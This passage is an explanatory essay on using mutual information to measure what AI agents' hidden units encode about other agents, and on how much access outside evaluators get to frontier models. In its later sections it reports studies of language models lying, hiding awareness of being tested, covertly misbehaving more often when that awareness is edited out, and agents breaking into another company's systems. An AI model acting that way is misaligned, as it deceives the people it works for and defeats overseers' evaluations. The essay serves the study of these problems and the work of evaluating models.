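One reply to the first example is that knowledge depends on the level of description. If we describe the computer's case atom by atom, it contains the object's location, and perhaps we should accept that it has knowledge in that sense. If we describe only its shape, colour and larger scratches, the information is gone. A related reply is that knowledge should be robust. The marks on the case are so faint that a slightly less precise measurement would miss them, and they mix with the effects of all the other light in the container. We could still read the computer's memory with the less precise measurement. Choosing a sensible bin width for a hidden unit's activations has the same purpose.

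These replies deal with the metal case, but not with a well-kept recording. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) describes a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and continues. It also saves all its sensor data to a hard drive. The data are robust and easy to read at a coarse level, and they have more mutual information with the track than does the internal model of a second go-kart, which plans its turns. But the recording has no effect on how the first go-kart drives.

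Flint therefore considers a test based on action. Suppose a right turn is replaced with a left turn just as the go-kart enters it. The go-kart that plans ahead will handle the left turn worse than if it had been approaching one all along, because it has already prepared for a right turn. The one with the hard drive will do equally well either way. By this test, an agent has knowledge of its surroundings to the extent that it performs worse when suddenly moved to new surroundings than if it had been there from the start. One could test for knowledge of a partner by secretly replacing the partner mid-episode.

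This test also has a counterexample. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone acts on the map. Flint finds it strange to deny that the map was knowledge. In a comment on Flint's essay, Charlie Steiner suggests that we count the map as knowledge because we expect someone could read it.

A hidden unit that nothing downstream uses is like the map if later training could connect it to the action, and like the marks on the metal case if no practical amount of training could. Usable information, described earlier, is one way to distinguish the two cases, but it measures what the researcher's probes can extract, which may be more or less than the network's later layers could.

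### A full bit for the wrong goal

Knowledge also has to be correct, but mutual information has no sign, so a unit that is reliably wrong scores as high as one that is reliably right. Suppose an agent has to block whichever door its opponent is heading for. One of its hidden units is on when the opponent is heading right and off when the opponent is heading left, but the rest of the network blocks the left door when the unit is on and the right door when it is off, so the agent always blocks the wrong door. The unit and the agent's action still each have a full bit of mutual information with the opponent's goal.

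Whether the unit is right or wrong depends on how the rest of the network uses it, which an intervention can show. If turning the unit on makes the agent block the left door, the network uses "on" to mean "left", and the recordings show that this is false in every episode. The score would be the same for an agent that always blocked the correct door.

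## What can be measured when a network or a mind is closed to inspection?

"Black box" can mean a system whose activations anyone can read but nobody can explain, like the evolved networks described earlier, or one whose activations outsiders can't read, like a person in conversation or a commercial language model on a company's servers. Mutual information works on the first kind because it requires recorded values but no understanding of the mechanism. In the second kind, outsiders can't score hidden units, and what they can still measure depends on which of the two agents is closed.

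*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to AI models. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and see its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of output words or some activations. White-box access covers all activations and lets the evaluator change them.

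### Both agents are open

In a simulation, the researcher can read the observing agent's activations and look up the other agent's state, so the methods in the earlier sections apply directly. Oguntola and colleagues needed access to every agent's belief units to calculate their prediction reward during training, but the trained agents can play without that access, even with human partners. A researcher who records a game with a human partner can still read the network but can't look up the partner's true state, which is the target variable.

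### Proxies for a goal nobody can look up

When the other agent is a person or a closed model, the researcher must replace the target variable $T$ with a proxy $\tilde T$. The proxy may be the goal the researcher told the person to pursue, the choice the person later made, or the person's report. Any of these can be wrong, because people forget instructions, change their minds and misreport.

Suppose the proxy's errors are independent noise, meaning that once the true goal is known, the proxy and the hidden unit $U$ have nothing further in common. By the data processing inequality,

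$$I(\tilde T;U) \le I(T;U)$$

so the noise can only lower the score. For example, a unit that matches a two-valued goal on 80% of trials has 0.28 bits of mutual information with it. If the proxy is right 90% of the time, the unit matches the proxy on 74% of trials ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$), and the score drops to 0.17 bits. Even a perfect unit would score only 0.53 bits. A researcher who knows the proxy's error rate can reverse the calculation and recover the 80%.

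The same inequality holds for an assigned instruction if the instruction affects the network only through the person's goal. But someone told to bluff may also speak more slowly, and a unit that responds to slow speech would then have high mutual information with the instruction even if it didn't encode the goal.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found signs of a similar problem when they trained probes to detect language models' own lies. In the training data, a reply counted as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on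 lies that arose in other ways. For two models, the probes were near chance on one of these other types, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer. The researchers suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of the instruction.

### Proxies that the observing agent has shaped

A proxy can also give a score that is too high if the observing agent influences it. Suppose an assistant guesses at random whether a user wants option A or option B, and tells the user its guess. A hidden unit that stores the guess has zero mutual information with what the user wants. When asked later what they had wanted, users repeat the assistant's guess 60% of the time and otherwise report their true preference. The unit then matches the report on 80% of trials ($0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5$) and scores 0.28 bits. The inequality fails because the unit affects the report without going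 through the user's preference.

Later choices have the same weakness, since the observing agent may have changed the person's mind. Researchers can avoid this by asking people for their goals before they meet the agent, or by assigning goals at random. If researchers can only ask afterwards, they could have the agent make random suggestions in some conversations and measure how often people repeat them.

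### What a single action shows

Now suppose the observing network is closed and the researcher sees only what it does. Let $U$ be its entire hidden state at one moment and $A$ the action it takes next. If the target variable can reach the action only through that state, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(T;A) \le I(T;U)$$

An agent that blocks the correct one of two equally likely doors on 80% of trials must hold at least 0.28 bits about its opponent's goal. This lower bound doesn't show which units hold the information. With a commercial product, the bound may apply only to the whole system rather than the network alone, because a search tool or a stored user profile could also have shaped the reply.

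The bound can be very loose. Suppose the agent always identifies the goal but chooses the matching door with probability 0.6. Its hidden state holds a full bit about the goal, but a single action reveals only 0.03 bits. A researcher who can see the action probabilities, as grey-box access sometimes allows, recovers the full bit. Repetition also helps when the researcher can return the agent to the same state, for example by resending a language model the same prompt. The majority of 101 such replies would identify the goal about 98% of the time, which implies that the hidden state holds at least 0.86 bits.

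Goyal and colleagues measured how much each level of access to a model improves lie detection. They gave their probes the text of a reply, then the word probabilities, then hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. The first hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for the missing access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

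In another task, the probes had to detect when a developer answered a query with a small classifier's response to a different input. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50 however much data they had, and access to the hidden layers raised the score. Hidden layers added little when the task was to measure how differently a classifier treats two groups, because that difference is a property of the outputs. Detecting another agent's belief seems more like the first two tasks, since an output may show little of that belief.

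### Why the bound fails over a whole episode

Combining all of an agent's actions in an episode to get a tighter bound doesn't work in general, because the other agent also changes the world between those actions.

Suppose the observing agent has no memory and starts by turning a lamp on or off at random. The other agent has a private bit. If the bit is 1, it flips the lamp's switch, and if the bit is 0, it leaves the lamp alone. The observing agent then looks at the lamp and presses a button marked "on" or "off" to match. A researcher can work out the private bit by comparing the observing agent's two actions, so the two actions together have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But the observing agent's hidden state has zero mutual information with the private bit at every step, because when the agent looks at the lamp, it has no record of how it first set the lamp.

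The researcher has used the record of the episode as a memory that the network lacks. Each action on its own still gives a valid bound, which is zero here. Outcomes such as the team's total score are even less suitable, because the other agent helps produce them.

### Silence in behaviour

The bound works in only one direction, so an action that carries no information about another agent doesn't show that the network encodes none. A poker player who has worked out that an opponent is bluffing may still fold because the pot is small. As with removing units, it is better to test situations where the best action depends on the other agent's state, though even then the agent may conceal what its network encodes.

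There is some evidence of such a gap in language models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of whether its Mythos Preview model recognised that it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness. The model expressed this awareness in its written reasoning in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that translates activations into text detected it in 6.5%. These tools can produce false positives, so the true gap is uncertain. The tests also concerned the model's awareness of its own situation rather than a partner's goal or belief.

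In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed passages about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether its reasoning treated the situation as a test. Researchers with ordinary black-box access can't make this edit.

### Mutual information between agents' actions

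Researchers can also compare one agent's actions with another's and ignore hidden states altogether. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such a measure as a reward in training. Agent $k$ earns extra reward when its action $a^k$ changes what agent $j$ is likely to do:

$$c^k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a^j|a^k,s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j|s^j)\,\big]$$

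Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $s^j$ is what agent $j$ observes. The first distribution gives the probabilities of $j$'s actions given what $k$ did, and the second averages those probabilities over every action $k$ might have taken. The reward's average over many steps equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, conditional on the state. This average is 0.53 bits in the earlier two-door example, where one agent follows the other 90% of the time.

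In one game, agents collected apples and cleaned a river. An agent trained with this reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view.

If the neighbour's next action depends on that movement, the single-action bound implies that the neighbour's hidden state carries information about it. The score doesn't show that the first agent's network encodes anything about the neighbour, because one thing can affect another without containing information about it, as a lighthouse affects ships.

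The measure also requires more than a record of actions, because two agents' actions can be related through earlier events. Jaques and colleagues therefore condition on the second agent's internal memory as well as its observation. They first calculated the reward directly from that agent's network. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others from their observed actions, so it no longer needed access to their networks, but the score then depended on the quality of its predictions.

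Timing also makes coordination hard to measure. The researchers measured the mutual information between one agent's action or message and another's next action, which misses any message that takes several steps to send. Influence was also rare, exceeding its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and the coordination scores were high only when the analysis was restricted to those steps. Averaging over a whole episode could therefore hide a strong link.

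*Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (Cuervo and Alzate, 2020) uses the learning agent's action probabilities as a proxy for its action, and a compressed version of what it sees of its neighbours one step later as a proxy for the other agents' actions. The learner may influence the second proxy without affecting its neighbours' actions. For example, if it steps sideways and a neighbour drops out of view, the proxy changes even though the neighbour did nothing in response.

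### The researcher chooses what to look for

Even with full access to both agents, a table of scores covers only the target variables that researchers chose to test. Suppose the other agent is to the left or right of the observing agent and is moving left or right, with all four combinations equally likely. A hidden unit is on exactly when the other agent is approaching. The unit has zero mutual information with the other agent's position and zero with its direction of movement, so a researcher who tested only those two variables would discard it. But it has one bit of mutual information with whether the other agent is approaching, which depends on both variables together.

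Oguntola and colleagues had to choose in advance which beliefs their agents' belief units would represent. They chose two, the identity of the target landmark and how much each agent's distance from it counted towards the reward. Anything else the network encodes about other agents could end up in the residual units, and scores for the two chosen beliefs wouldn't reveal it.

A simulation partly solves this problem because the researcher can record the other agent's complete internal state. Any goal, belief or skill calculated from that state has at most as much mutual information with a unit as the state itself does. If the score for the complete state is zero, the score for each of these variables is also zero. However, a complete state usually has many dimensions, which makes its score difficult to estimate, and a positive score doesn't show what the unit encodes. Nobody can record a human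 partner's complete state. The researcher can use the person's future behaviour as a broad target instead, but that is again a proxy.

### Who can read the activations of leading models

Anyone with enough computing power can read the activations of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Goyal and colleagues could compare levels of access because all four of their language models were open-weight. The developers of the leading closed models decide who can read those models' activations.

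In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes for less than a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received access to model internals. In May, Apollo Research argued that evaluators should get intermediate activations by default whenever a model might be recognising tests or deliberately underperforming.

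Developers have since begun to let some evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March, one researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems, but could not query the model involved. Neither trial was a study of hidden units. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access".

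OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers inside the company to analyse model internals. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The access listed for its first stage includes model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Activations are not listed, although access to checkpoints might include them.

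Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from safety researchers. Most outsiders who want to measure how strongly hidden units relate to a user's goal or belief will therefore have to use open-weight models, and their results may not carry over to closed ones. Even among the four open-weight models that Goyal and colleagues tested, full access raised AUROC by 0.21 for one and by only 0.08 for another.
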